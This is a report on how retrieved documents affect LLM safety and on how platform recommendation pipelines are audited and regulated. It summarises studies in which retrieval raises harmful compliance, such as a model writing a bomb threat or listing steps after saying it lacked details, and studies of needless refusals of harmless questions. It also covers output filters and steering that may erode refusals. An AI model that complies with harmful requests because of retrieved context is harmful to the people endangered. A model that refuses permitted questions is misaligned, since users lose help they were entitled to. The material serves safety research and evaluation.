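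One likely reason is that developers usually do safety training on questions without documents, as She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) point out in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*. An and colleagues also suggest that a harmless text on a dangerous subject can lead the model to recall dangerous facts from its training.

The same thing happens in agents, where the model runs searches itself. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) found that refusal rates fell on all four of its test sets once agents could retrieve information, and that adding safety instructions recovered only part of the loss. It attributes the drop to instructions such as "search the web", which direct the model towards finishing a task rather than judging it.

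### The same question with different documents

A poor retriever can distort these comparisons by failing to find the dangerous page, which makes the system look safe. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) avoid this problem in *RAG-Safety-Bench* by choosing the documents themselves. They used a language model to write harmful questions that particular Wikipedia articles can answer, and gave 346 of them to five open models. They tested each model on every question with no documents, with the article that contains the answer, with articles on the same subject that lack the answer, and with random articles on harmless subjects.

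The table shows accuracy for two of the models. An answer counts as accurate if it contains the specific dangerous information requested in the question.

| Documents supplied | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4% | 15.9% |
| The article with the answer | 41.3% | 82.9% |
| Same subject, no answer | 4.3% | 17.3% |
| Random harmless articles | 0.3% | 2.3% |

Three safety classifiers judged harmfulness separately from accuracy, and a response counted as harmful if at least two flagged it. The harmfulness rates were lower than the accuracy figures, but for all five models they were highest with the article that contains the answer. With articles on the same subject, Llama, Gemma and Ministral stayed at or below their rates without documents, while Phi's rate rose slightly and Qwen's rose more. In one case, Qwen wrote that the documents didn't contain the requested details,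 then listed steps anyway.

The classifiers did not judge some accurate responses harmful. Many of these described historical events or nonviolent crimes, and Indira Saravanan and Fraser think the classifiers should probably have flagged them. In others, the model gave the information but said it was for educational purposes only.

Random documents gave the safest results, mainly because the prompt told the model to answer only from the documents whenever it included any. A model given only gardening articles could truthfully reply that they didn't cover the question, and such refusals were most common with random documents. They are weak evidence of safety training, since the same model may well answer once the retriever finds a more relevant page. But the result is evidence against explaining the risk by saying that any long input weakens safety training.

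The articles with the answers came from Wikipedia, a source that most operators would accept, so source controls would not keep them out.

### Pages that warn against the request

AgentREVEAL, the test framework in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, uses 1,405 real web pages and 320 harmful requests. A language model graded each page's stance from 1 (argues against the requested behaviour) to 5 (directly helps with it). Eight open models then answered the requests, and GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

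The average harm score was 1.80 without a page and 2.91 with pages that help with the behaviour. Even pages that argue against the behaviour, such as warnings and disclaimers, raised the score to 2.25. This 25% rise in the average score doesn't mean that 25% more requests succeeded. The score rose in seven of the eight models, and the paper calls this the Safe Source Paradox.

The page's subject seems to matter more than its stance. With pages on unrelated subjects, the average score was 1.72, slightly below the score without any page. The harmful details in an answer were often missing from the page, so the model must have supplied them. In one example, a page about evacuating a building led a model to write a bomb threat that it had refused to write without the page.

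A further test replaced the subject-specific words in the warning with neutral placeholders. Qwen-2.5-7B's estimated probability of refusing was 83% without a page, 18% with the warning page and 65% with the masked version. The test covered only two models, both from the Qwen family.

### Fetching the page before the request

The way a page reaches the model also affects the answer. AgentREVEAL compares three ways of delivering the same text:

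- The prompt contains the text of the page. The average harm score was 2.47.
- The model reads the harmful request and fetches the page with a tool before answering. The average was 2.66.
- The model fetches the page in reply to a neutral message, and the harmful request comes in the next message. The average was 2.44.

*Relevance as a Vulnerability* attributes the gap between the last two to "commitment bias", meaning that a model is less likely to refuse a request it has already begun to act on. Adding a neutral greeting while keeping the fetch and the request together lowered the score only about a third as much as separating them did. This suggests that the extra message, which gives the model another chance to refuse, accounts for only part of the drop.

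Fetching first raised the share of correct answers on a set of trivia questions from 68.5% to 85.0%. It suits products where the user pastes a link or selects a file. It is harder to use when the model has to search, because the system needs the request to know what to look for. The remaining score of 2.44 is also well above 1.80.

Developers can also train for safety with retrieval switched on. *SafeSearch* (2025) rewards a search agent for useful answers and safe queries, and penalises unsafe queries. Harmful outputs fell by over 90% compared with an agent trained only to be useful, and accuracy on ordinary questions stayed about the same. The test covered two small models searching a copy of Wikipedia, where dangerous pages are rarer than on the open web.

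### Why the studies disagree about harmless documents

AgentREVEAL found that even pages opposing a harmful act usually make answers worse. In RAG-Safety-Bench, harmless articles on the subject made little difference to most models. The two studies disagree less than these findings suggest, because the three models that both tested behaved similarly in each.

| Model | RAG-Safety-Bench: harmful answers with on-topic articles, compared with none | AgentREVEAL: harm score without a page, then with an opposing page |
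|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | About the same or lower | 2.02 → 1.97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | About the same or lower | 1.76 → 1.93 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Higher | 1.97 → 2.90 |

The rise for Llama in AgentREVEAL was not statistically reliable. Four of the study's eight models are from the Qwen family, and their scores rose by an average of 0.7 points with an opposing page, compared with 0.2 for the other four. So much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of models.

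The designs differ too. RAG-Safety-Bench tells the model to use only the documents, so it can easily justify declining when they lack the answer. AgentREVEAL asks for a response "based on the content", which leaves the model freer to add facts from its training. RAG-Safety-Bench also asks factual questions and excludes requests to write harmful material. AgentREVEAL's requests may be easier to fulfil with an unhelpful page, because a model can write a threat without any facts from the page. Finally, AgentREVEAL's five-point scale records partial help that a vote between "safe" and "unsafe" can miss.

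An and colleagues' result for Llama-3-8B is harder to reconcile with the others, since most of that increase occurred with safe documents. Some of those documents may have contained the answer. An encyclopedia article about a weapon can seem safe and still describe how the weapon works. Indira Saravanan and Fraser checked their on-topic articles to exclude such cases.

An operator also can't rely on a model's safety score if it was measured without documents. Qwen was the third safest of the five models in RAG-Safety-Bench without documents, but the least safe when it had the article containing the answer.

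### Evidence on commercial models

AgentREVEAL repeated the test with opposing pages on six larger models from 2023 to 2025. Excluding copyright requests, the average harm score rose by 0.07 to 0.09 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by 0.22 for DeepSeek-V3, and by 0.39 and 0.61 for two Gemini Flash models. A rise of 0.08 could mean that one answer in 50 changed from full refusal to full compliance, or that more answers changed slightly. Fetching the page first lowered the score for five of the six models but raised it by 0.37 points for DeepSeek-V3.

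All six models have newer successors, and these results don't show whether retrieval still weakens the newer versions. Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested no commercial models because submitting their questions would have broken the providers' terms of service. They ask researchers with internal access to run the benchmark and publish the results.

### What checks before the answer miss

*Relevance as a Vulnerability* tested several ways to stop these answers earlier in the pipeline. Its filters used Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta.

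| Check or change | Result |
|---|---|
| Classify the page alone | Flags 39.4% of the most helpful pages and 18.8% of opposing ones |
| Replace the page with a summary | The rise in harm score shrinks from 0.92 to 0.58 |
| Supply only the five most relevant passages | The rise shrinks from 0.92 to 0.88 |
| Classify the request and page together | Flags 86.1% of harmful pairs and none of 488 harmless ones |
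| Classify the request alone | Flags 97.1% of the same harmful requests |

Summaries and extracts keep the page's subject, which may explain why they help only partly. Choosing passages by their relevance to a harmful request may even select the most dangerous ones.

The classifier worked best on the request alone, and adding the page to its input made it worse. But the test requests stated their harmful purpose openly. When the researchers replaced them with a neutral instruction to summarise the page, the classifier flagged none of the requests and only 35% of the request-page pairs. It was right to leave some of the other pairs unflagged, since many summaries of such pages would be harmless. Whether a summary is harmful depends on what the model writes, which no earlier check can examine.

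### Filtering the finished answer

AgentREVEAL also tested Llama Guard 3 as an output filter. The filter received the request and the answer but not the page, and the system replaced every flagged answer with a refusal. An attack counted as successful if the answer scored at least 3 out of 5.

| How the model received the page | Attack success without the filter | Attack success with the filter | False positives |
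|---|---|---|---|
| No page | 24.6% | 3.6% | 7–9% |
| Text in the prompt | 37.9% | 5.0% | 14–18% |
| Fetched after the harmful request | 46.4% | 5.1% | 21–25% |
| Fetched before the harmful request | 38.1% | 4.3% | 15–19% |

Filtering the generated answer was by far the most effective of the changes tested after retrieval. The filter stopped about 89% of otherwise successful attacks when the model fetched a page after the request, compared with 85% when there was no page. More attacks still got through with retrieval because nearly twice as many succeeded before filtering.

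The false-positive rate was high, at 21–25%, but replacing the wrongly flagged answers with a standard refusal does limited damage. Every request in this test was harmful, so those answers were refusals or responses that gave little real help. The test doesn't show how often the filter would block answers to ordinary questions.

The choice of classifier also affects which subjects the filter covers. RAG-Safety-Bench judges answers with three classifiers that an operator could also use as output filters. Of the answers about fraud and scams, WildGuard flagged 16.2%, Llama Guard 3 flagged 14.8% and ShieldGemma flagged 0.2%. Of those about chemical weapons, ShieldGemma flagged 33%, about twice as many as Llama Guard 3. ShieldGemma checks for dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual material, so fraud may fall outside its rules. The three classifiers' overall rates were much closer,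 between 14% and 20%, and don't show these differences between subjects.

### Whether the filter should read the documents

She et al. tested the effect of showing the filter everything the model saw, using three versions of Llama Guard and two open models from OpenAI as filters. Each filter judged answers twice, first with only the question and then with five retrieved Wikipedia texts added. The roughly 54,000 answers came from eight models.

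The extra text changed the verdict in 5 to 15% of cases, depending on the filter, and in 8.4% on average. The researchers checked 150 of these changes by hand and found that 64% had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. That is roughly five new mistakes and three corrections per 100 answers.

Adding a single document caused most of the changes, and further documents added few. For most of the filters, random documents caused slightly fewer changes than relevant ones. Giving the larger OpenAI model more time to reason reduced its changes by only about 1.5 percentage points, and telling the filters to ignore the documents also helped only a little.

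A harm filter should therefore probably read only the question and the answer. But some errors, such as a medicine dose that the model copied wrongly, can be found only by comparing the answer with its source documents. An operator can do this in a separate check, so that the documents don't affect the verdict on harm.

### When retrieved text causes needless refusals

Retrieval can also make a model refuse a harmless question. Someone might ask how doctors assess chest pain, and the retriever might return two useful pages and one that describes forging a medical certificate. In *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) built a test set of such cases. Each question comes with three, five or seven texts, some or all of which may be harmful.

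Llama-3.1-8B refused 53.4% of the harmless questions, while Qwen1.5-7B refused 4.7%. A closely related Llama model refused more often when given more harmful texts, and it was most likely to refuse questions about chemistry, followed by medicine and law. Harmless texts alone had little effect on its refusals. Removing harmful texts before they reach the model should therefore prevent many needless refusals, which an output filter can't do because it receives only the refusal.

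Some of these refusals may have been reasonable, because the model had instructions to use only the supplied texts. If all of those texts were harmful, they may not have contained a good answer.

The proposed remedy changes the model's internal state while it writes. Maskey and colleagues record the numbers inside one layer of the model and average them over harmless questions that it answered. They do the same for harmless questions that it refused, and subtract the second average from the first. The result, $v$, points from refusing towards answering. For every word fragment that the model writes, they replace the layer's state $h$ with

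$$h + \alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. This needs no retraining, and it cut needless refusals to 4.3% for Llama and to zero for Qwen.

These results don't cover the main risk, which is that the same steering could make the model answer harmful questions. The paper says that the method preserves legitimate refusals but gives no refusal rate for harmful questions after steering. The paper also counts any attempt at an answer as a success, even if the answer is wrong. The researchers chose the layer and steering strength using part of the test set, which probably makes the results look somewhat better than they would on new questions.

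### Delay and streamed text

Most chat services show an answer while the model is still writing it. If the service instead holds the text back so that an output filter can check the full answer, the user has to wait. At 40 tokens a second, an 800-token answer takes 20 seconds to write. If the service shows the text immediately, the user may read or copy a harmful passage before the filter removes it.

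Checking the answer in small pieces is a compromise. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) holds back each sentence until a small classifier has checked the answer so far, while the main model writes the next sentence. Each check takes 36 milliseconds, and an average answer in the paper's simulation has 16 pieces, so pausing the model for every check would add 576 milliseconds. Running the checks in parallel adds only 36 milliseconds, as long as the model takes longer to write a piece than the classifier takes to check it. At 320 tokens a second, the model writes pieces faster than the classifier can check them, and the delay grows to about 100 milliseconds.

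SentGuard caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences, averaged over five test sets. It also flagged 7.41% of safe answers at some point. Repeated checks make false alarms more likely, because one mistake is enough to interrupt an answer. If a filter had a 0.5% chance of wrongly flagging a safe answer at each check, independent of the other checks, it would interrupt about 8% of safe answers that are checked 16 times.

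More capable general models are not necessarily better at judging unfinished answers. Without special training for the task, GPT-5.5 caught 66% of unsafe answers within two sentences and flagged 18% of safe ones. On complete answers, its combined score for precision and recall was 86.1%, close to SentGuard's 88.7%, so its main difficulty was judging unfinished text. All five test sets contain only conversations without retrieved documents. In RAG, the harmful part may appear late, after several accurate and harmless sentences.

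*Predict, Don't React* (2026) describes a filter meant to act even earlier, by estimating how harmful the likely continuations of an unfinished answer are. It missed fewer unsafe answers than a comparable filter that looks for the point where the harm begins. But if a filter stops an answer because of what might come next, nobody can check whether the harmful part would have followed.

Commercial services offer the same choice between delaying an answer and exposing users to unchecked text. By default, Amazon Web Services (AWS) holds back each piece of an answer until its filter has scanned it, according to *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) lists a default interval of 50 characters, or about eight words. A longer interval means fewer checks but larger pieces.

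Microsoft also holds text back by default. Its alternative adds no delay, but up to about 1,000 characters can appear before a warning, according to *content streaming*, which is enough for a short set of instructions. When Microsoft (2023) introduced this option, it acknowledged that users might see some harmful text and limited access to approved customers. The later documentation lists it as open to all customers.

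### Links and citations

RAG answers often cite their sources, and a filter that reads only the answer will miss harmful content on the cited pages. Suppose someone asks about taking a large dose of a medicine. The model generates a warning against it but cites a forum thread that gives the dose. The filter passes the answer because its text is safe, but the user can follow the link to the dangerous information.

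The operator can keep an eligibility label with each retrieved document and allow the answer to link only to documents this viewer may see. Opening every link during the request would add delay and is mostly unnecessary, because the system has already retrieved the pages. The system should also remove any address that doesn't match a retrieved document, since the model may have invented it or copied it from a page that nobody checked.

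A page can change after the system stores its copy, so the filter may approve a citation because the stored article is harmless, even though the link now leads to something else. Rechecking popular links, as TikTok does with popular videos, would catch some of these changes.

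## How early stages escape audits and regulation

A platform's engineers can inspect every stage of its pipeline, but outsiders usually see only the finished page. Many outside audits therefore use test accounts, which researchers set up to resemble a particular kind of user. Amnesty International, for example, tested TikTok with accounts registered as 13-year-olds.

### What a test account can show

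Suppose an auditor knows of a harmful post, and it never appears in the test account's feed. Several things could have happened:

- A stored label made the post ineligible for recommendation.
- The candidate generator didn't fetch it, for reasons unrelated to safety.
- The ranker gave it a low score, with or without a safety penalty.
- The final filter removed it.

The auditor can rule out a few explanations, such as deletion if a direct link to the post still works. On X, following an author lifts 26 of the visibility checks, so the auditor could compare an account that follows the author with one that doesn't. But following also changes which source supplies the post and how the ranker scores it, so a difference between the two feeds wouldn't prove that a safety rule caused it.

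Loading more pages only slowly improves an auditor's ability to detect reduced reach. A post that normally appears in one feed in 1,000 would appear about ten times in 10,000 feeds. If the platform halved the post's reach, it would appear about five times, and chance alone could produce that difference.

Harmful posts that do appear are just as hard to explain. If TikTok had fetched far more harmful videos than it showed to Amnesty's accounts, its candidate generator would need to change, but if it had fetched only slightly more, the filter would be the weaker part.

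Some tests may measure a different pipeline from the one people use. In October 2026, Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, published research on AI tools and ordinary search engines. It found that 20.3% of searches for pornography returned links to sites with no apparent age checks or blocking of UK visitors. According to *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, a timeline by the law firm Reed Smith, Ofcom tested developer interfaces instead of consumer products, so the figure doesn't directly measure what children see. A consumer product could apply a final filter that its developer interface lacks.

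### Three pipelines with the same exposure

The table compares three versions of the invented platform from earlier sections, each fetching 1,000 candidates and showing ten. Harmful posts are more common here than in those sections, and without any safety check they would make up 100 of the 1,000 candidates. Harm does not affect the ranking except through the demotion in pipeline C. The checks' errors are independent, and the table leaves out any posts that replace removed ones.

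| | Pipeline A | Pipeline B | Pipeline C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks | Filter at retrieval, final filter | Final filter only | Demotion, final filter |
| Harmful posts among 1,000 candidates | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Harmful posts among the ten selected | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Share of those that the final filter catches | 90% | 99% | 90% |
| Harmful posts seen per page | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Seen per page if the final filter fails | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
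| Seen per page if the earlier check fails | 0.1 | No earlier check | 0.1 |

An auditor who loaded 1,000 pages from each pipeline would see about ten harmful posts in each, though the count would usually vary by chance between 4 and 17. The three pipelines would look the same, even though B has ten times as many harmful candidates as A.

At 10 million requests a day, users of pipelines A and B normally see about 4,200 harmful posts an hour in each. If the final filter stopped working, that would rise to about 42,000 an hour in A and 417,000 in B.

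C has as many harmful candidates as B but is less dangerous, because its demotion keeps most of them away from the final filter. An outage of that filter therefore does no more damage in C than in A. An auditor would need figures from several stages to compare the three.

Auditors with access to the early stages can also check far fewer items. If reviewers checked 1,000 candidates drawn at random from many requests, they would find about 10 harmful ones in A and 100 in B, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

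### Measuring harm as it enters and leaves each stage

If $p_{\text{in}}$ is the prevalence of harmful items entering a stage and $p_{\text{out}}$ is the prevalence leaving it, the ratio

$$\frac{p_{\text{out}}}{p_{\text{in}}}$$

shows how the stage changes the mix. In the platform's original version, harmful items made up 0.1% of the collection, 1% of the candidates and 3% of the top 100. Candidate generation therefore made harm ten times as common, and ranking made it three times as common again. The final page alone wouldn't reveal that candidate generation was the larger problem.

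People or a separate classifier must label the samples, because a filter that labelled its own output would always measure a prevalence of zero.

Later stages usually need larger samples, because a working pipeline leaves less harm to count. The standard error of a measured prevalence $p$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of items reviewed. With 10,000 items, an auditor could measure a prevalence of 1% to within about 0.2 percentage points. At 0.1%, the margin would be about 0.06 points, which is more than half of the figure itself. At one minute per item, either sample takes reviewers 167 hours.

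Prevalence figures don't show how many harmless items a stage removes. To estimate that number, an auditor needs a random sample of removals, and appeals are too skewed to replace it. On the invented platform, 48% of the candidates the check flags are harmful, and a random sample of 400 of them would measure that share to within about five percentage points.

The auditor also has to decide whether to sample removals or distinct posts. A post that the filter removed from a million feeds counts a million times among removals but once among distinct posts. The auditor can sample removals to estimate what readers lose, or distinct posts to estimate how many authors the mistakes affect.

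Filters inside retrieval are harder to sample because they leave no list of removed items. A filtered search returns the items that pass and may never examine most of the others. To find what the filter kept out, the auditor has to rerun the query without it and compare the results.

### Replaying requests and recording rules

Replay extends that comparison to the whole pipeline. The operator saves all the inputs to a sample of requests, including the viewer's data, the index and the labels at the time. It then runs each request again with one check disabled, without showing anyone the result. In pipeline C, disabling the demotion would raise the harmful posts per page from 0.01 to 0.1, even with the final filter still working. Test accounts might reveal such a failure, but not which check had caused it.

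Disabling one check at a time can make useful checks look pointless. If two filters both catch the same 90% of harmful posts, disabling either changes nothing, but disabling both makes exposure ten times higher. An operator that tested each filter only on its own might switch both off. Replays should therefore include some runs with several checks disabled together.

Replay also can't show how people would have reacted to a different page, or how those reactions would have changed their next recommendations. The saved requests contain reading histories, so an outside auditor would probably have to work on the company's own computers.

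The easiest measurement to collect is a log of which rule acted on each item, along with the stage, the label and the model's score. But a log usually records only the first rule that acted. For example, X filters out posts from authors the viewer has blocked before ranking, so a violent post from a blocked author never reaches the violence check. If X moved the violence check to the front, the log would show a sudden rise in violent posts even though the posts hadn't changed. To avoid this, the system can run every rule on every candidate for a sample of requests and record all the results.

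Logging every candidate would take a lot of storage. The hypothetical platform examines 10 billion candidates a day, but logging only one request in 1,000 would reduce that to 10 million entries a day.

Nobody appears to have published an outside audit that measured harm at each stage of a commercial feed. The closest published evidence comes from company staff, such as the Meta engineers who traced most bad results in group search to embedding retrieval. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to pay for a yearly independent audit, and the auditors can demand internal data. But their task is to judge whether the platform complies with the law, and they don't have to report the number of harmful candidates.

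### What X published and withheld

X has disclosed more of its pipeline than most platforms. According to Social Media Today, the company published part of its code in 2023 and promised regular updates, but never made any. It disclosed more in 2026, when the May release included the order of the filters and the August release added the code behind the safety labels that can limit a post's reach.

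| Part of the system | What X released | What outsiders still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | Code for the stages, filters and scoring | Proof that X runs the same code |
| Spam classifier | The code around it and part of its prompt | The main instructions to the model |
| Ranking model | A small version of about three gigabytes | The weights of the larger model that X uses |
| Retrieval | A description of the method | Access to the live server and its index of posts |

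According to a comment in the code, X left out the prompts in order to "reduce gameability". This is a reasonable concern, since a spammer who knew the exact instructions could write posts to get around them. But leaving them out also means that outsiders can't check what the model counts as spam. X could show the prompts to an auditor in confidence.

Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, suggested that users give the code and their account data to a language model and ask what affects their posts' visibility. That could help them find the rule behind a label, but it couldn't reliably explain an ordinary low score, which depends on the unpublished weights. Likewise, the complete code of pipelines A and B wouldn't show how many harmful candidates either one has, because that depends on the posts, the labels and the trained models.

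Labels on X can also differ between viewers. In *Demoted, but not labelled*, Clayton Bax, who writes as Onyx Digital Intelligence, examined the August code and found that a label can apply only in certain countries or to certain viewers, expire at a set time, or belong to an experiment. A test account in Germany might miss a restriction that applies in France. Bax couldn't tell how often X uses these options.

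### Demotion without a visible label

Bax's main finding concerns replies that X's systems judge to be spam. The code takes two separate actions on such a reply:

1. It tries to attach a safety label. Before doing so, it checks whether the author has a high internal reputation score or a grey government badge. If so, it skips the label.
2. It sets the reply's ranking score to zero, whether or not it attached the label.

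A reply from an exempt account can therefore be demoted without receiving a label. X's new "Under the Hood" tool lets people download the labels on their posts from the past month, so it would probably show nothing for that reply.

Two spam checks could still affect exempt accounts. The check for coordinated spam usually skips their replies, but it can flag several posts in a thread at once, including an earlier reply by an exempt account. Another check rates replies from 0 to 3 in threads where the original author or the person being answered has more than 15,000 followers. This check has no exemption at the start, so an exempt account whose reply gets a 0 would lose its ranking score without getting a label.

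Onyx Digital Intelligence describes the limits of the finding. Bax read one version of the code, dated August 13, and doesn't know how often the gap occurs. X was testing the tool with a random group of accounts at least a year old, which didn't include his. He inferred that the tool uses the part of the code that returns labels, and says he would narrow his claim if the download included ranking scores.

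The two actions are simple steps in the code, so Bax is probably right about what the code does. It's less clear whom this harms. A label can limit a reply's reach, so skipping the label may benefit the exempt accounts, though they also lose the record of their demotion. X could provide the missing record by having the tool show every score that a safety check has changed.

The same code shows why testing a classifier alone isn't enough. After the model flags posts as coordinated spam, X discards the result if the model flagged only one post, if the newest reply wasn't flagged, or if the thread's original author had already replied to the newest reply's author. An auditor who counted the model's detections would overestimate the number of demotions.

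X already collects some of the figures that a stage-by-stage audit would need. According to Onyx Digital Intelligence, the code counts detections, discarded results, invalid model outputs and labels skipped because of the exemption. Bax found no published figure for the skipped labels and has asked X for one.

### Ofcom's rules for children's feeds

The UK's Online Safety Act sets duties, and Ofcom's codes recommend measures for meeting them. A platform that follows the recommended measures counts as complying with the related duties. It may use other methods, but must then record how they meet the duties.

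Two measures in Ofcom's *Protection of Children Code of Practice for user-to-user services* cover recommendations. PCU E1 applies to primary priority content, meaning pornography and material that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Platforms should exclude posts that may contain it from a UK user's feed unless a "highly effective" age check has shown that the user is an adult. PCU E2 covers priority content, such as violent or abusive material, and some other identified harms. Platforms should exclude such posts or give them "a low degree of prominence".

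Under both measures, the platform should identify the relevant information it has, design the recommender to account for it, and ensure that the feed gives the required result. Neither measure specifies the stage at which the platform should act. A platform could comply with E1 by filtering the index, filtering during retrieval, or filtering just before display, so pipelines A and B could both comply. E2 also permits demotion but sets no numerical threshold for "low", so a demoted post could still appear near the top when few others compete with it.

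The word "potentially" makes both measures stricter. A platform has to act on suspected content before a moderator confirms the suspicion, and can stop only if moderators review and clear the post. This trades more wrongful removals for less missed harm. But the duty depends on the information available, and neither measure recommends a particular detection technology. A post that nobody has reported and no classifier has flagged could still reach a child's feed without the platform breaking the recommendation.

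Under a third measure, PCU E3, large services at sufficient risk should let children give negative feedback on a post. The platform should then remove that post from the child's feed and make similar ones less likely to appear. Platforms could do this by changing the candidate generator, the ranker or both, and again the code doesn't specify which.

Ofcom has since moved towards stricter rules for suspected illegal content. In 2025 it proposed that platforms shouldn't recommend potentially illegal material until someone had checked it, according to Mondaq's *Ofcom consults on additional online safety measures*. *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ofcom's final decision of November 16, 2026 requires platforms to keep suspected terrorist, hate, suicide and self-harm content out of children's recommendation feeds. The rules would take effect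 in February 2027 if Parliament approves them. Martin mentions only children's feeds, so Ofcom may have narrowed its proposal.

Barring a platform from recommending a suspected post "until someone has checked it" is close to a rule about order, because the check has to come before the recommendation. But the rule applies only once a post is under suspicion. A platform could comply by using a final filter to hold back suspected posts, however many of them its candidate generator fetched.

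### Ofcom's findings on TikTok, YouTube and children

In March 2026 Ofcom asked six major services to strengthen their protections for children. TikTok and YouTube did not commit to any significant changes to their feeds, which they said were already safe for children. Ofcom (2026) replied in May that its evidence suggested otherwise. Over four weeks, 73% of children aged 11 to 17 had encountered harmful content, and 35% of those, or about a quarter of all children in the age group, recalled seeing it while scrolling through a feed.

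Among secondary-school children who had seen harmful content, 53% remembered seeing some on TikTok, 36% on YouTube and 34% on Instagram. A Lisbon Council chart based on Ofcom's data shows that TikTok's share had risen nine percentage points since before the children's duties began in July 2025, while Facebook's had fallen from 38% to 31%. These figures rely on memory and don't adjust for how long children spend on each service, so they don't show which service has the best filters.

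Ofcom's October report covered the first nine months of the duties and again found no significant change in the share of children exposed. EconoTimes' *Ofcom Finds No Significant Change in UK Children's Exposure to Harmful Content* (2026) points out that this measures how many children saw harmful content, not how often. The difference could be large. Suppose every child saw an average of 20 harmful posts in four weeks, spread at random, and platforms then removed 80% of them. The average would fall to four, but

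$$1 - e^{-4} \approx 98\%$$

of children would still see at least one. So the flat figure doesn't prove that the filters achieved nothing, although it gives no evidence that they worked either.

Users are also exposed to harm outside their feeds. Another Lisbon Council chart shows that the share of exposure through comments rose from 14% to 21%, while the share through feeds stayed fairly stable. A filter applied only to recommended posts doesn't cover the comments below them.

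In July 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into TikTok's protection of children, focusing particularly on how it checks ages. TikTok said it was confident it met its obligations and pointed to technology that infers a user's age from their behaviour. An Ofcom director said the regulator's guidance doesn't list this as an effective method, according to ChinaTechNews' *TikTok's child safety measures* (2026). An age check comes before every stage of the pipeline. If it classifies a 14-year-old as an adult, every later filter can work correctly and still apply the wrong rule.

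Ofcom may soon be able to examine more of the platforms' internal systems. It has sent Meta, TikTok and YouTube legally binding requests for information about how they detect harmful content and keep it from children. In May it was also considering independent audits by a skilled expert and remote inspections, in which it would watch algorithms and moderation systems work in real time. Either could reveal how many harmful candidates the final filter receives, if Ofcom asked for that figure. Inspectors would need to watch many requests, for the same reason that a test account needs thousands of pages.

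### What the EU's Digital Services Act can reveal

The Digital Services Act approaches the problem through notices, explanations and access to data. Articles 34 and 40 apply to very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

| Article | What the company must do | What this can reveal about early stages |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | Give people reasons when it restricts their content, including by demotion | Individual decisions to filter or demote a post |
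| 27 | Explain the main parameters of its recommender system | The main criteria, but no error rates or counts |
| 34 | Assess systemic risks at least once a year, including those from its recommender and moderation systems | Harm at each stage, if the company chooses to measure it |
| 40 | Give data to regulators and approved researchers | Samples of candidates and removed items, if they exist |

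Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain restrictions they impose because content is illegal or breaks their terms. If a retriever has learned to give low scores to posts in one dialect, the people who write them may lose many readers, but the platform does not have to explain this because it has made no decision about any single post. The article therefore covers deliberate demotion better than mistakes in candidate generation.

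Onyx Digital Intelligence argues that a reply with a score of zero and a safety label is, on the face of it, a restriction that requires a statement of reasons. The same reasoning would apply to a reply with only the zero score. X might answer that Article 17 exempts deceptive, high-volume commercial content, but coordinated replies aren't always commercial.

Article 27 doesn't require platforms to publish source code or prompts, so X didn't break it by withholding them. No other rule required X to publish the prompts. Bax adds that the transparency rules contain no exemption for "gameability".

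Article 34 could reach furthest into the pipeline, since a company can hardly assess its recommender's risks without looking at candidate generation. But the law doesn't prescribe the measurements. A company could report that harmful posts make up 0.1% of views, which is true of pipelines A, B and C. Article 35 then requires the company to take measures to reduce the risks, but lets it choose the stage at which to apply them.

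Under Article 40, regulators can require a platform to explain how its recommender works and is tested. Approved researchers can request data to study systemic risks, which in principle could include random samples of candidates and removals. A platform can seek changes to a request if it doesn't have the data, or if handing it over would seriously endanger security or confidential information. Candidate lists normally exist for less than a second, so a platform that never stores them may have nothing to hand over. Requiring platforms to keep a small random sample would make the right to request data much more useful.

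On December 5, 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million over its blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. It was the Commission's first decision that a company had broken the Digital Services Act. On January 26, 2026, the Commission extended a separate proceeding against X, open since December 2023, to cover how X manages the risks of its recommender systems. Onyx Digital Intelligence described that part as still open after the August release. Bax has asked the Commission whether it covers labels on replies.

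A user's right to an explanation also depends on where they live. An EU user can demand reasons for a demotion, but Bax concludes that a South African user whose reply got the same label would have no comparable right.

### Rules about outcomes and rules about stages

Ofcom's rules E1 and E2 specify what a child's feed should contain and leave the method to the platform. This lets a small forum use a simple filter and a large video service use several. It also keeps the rules usable when the technology changes. A rule about candidate generation, for example, would be hard to apply to Kuaishou's OneRec, which replaced retrieval and ranking with a single model.

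A rule that limits only normal exposure would treat pipelines A and B as equally safe, although a filter failure in B would expose people to ten times as much harm as one in A. The regulator would learn of the difference only after the filter failed.

A limit at one stage would catch the problem earlier but could be easy to get around. Suppose a regulator required that at most 1% of candidates be harmful. Pipeline B could comply by fetching 9,000 more harmless candidates and keeping all 100 harmful ones. If the ranker gave the extra candidates low scores, the final filter would receive as many harmful posts as before. The operator could also comply by removing anything slightly suspicious, including many harmless posts. Pipeline C would break the rule even though it withstands a failure of its final filter as well as A does.

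A rule could instead limit how many harmful posts users see, both in normal operation and when any one check fails. For example, it could allow 0.01 harmful posts per page normally and 0.1 with one check disabled. Pipelines A and C would pass, and B would fail because its users would see one harmful post per page. The rule wouldn't have to name a stage, and B's operator could comply by adding a filter at retrieval, a demotion or a second final filter that makes different mistakes.

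Only the platform can run such a test, so a regulator would need to choose the requests itself and have independent reviewers label the results. Replay also can't switch off a penalty that training has built into a model's weights. For a system like OneRec, the platform would have to train a comparison model without the penalty, which could cost far more than replaying requests. The test would therefore suit very large services better than small ones and work best for separate filters and demotions that an engineer can turn off.
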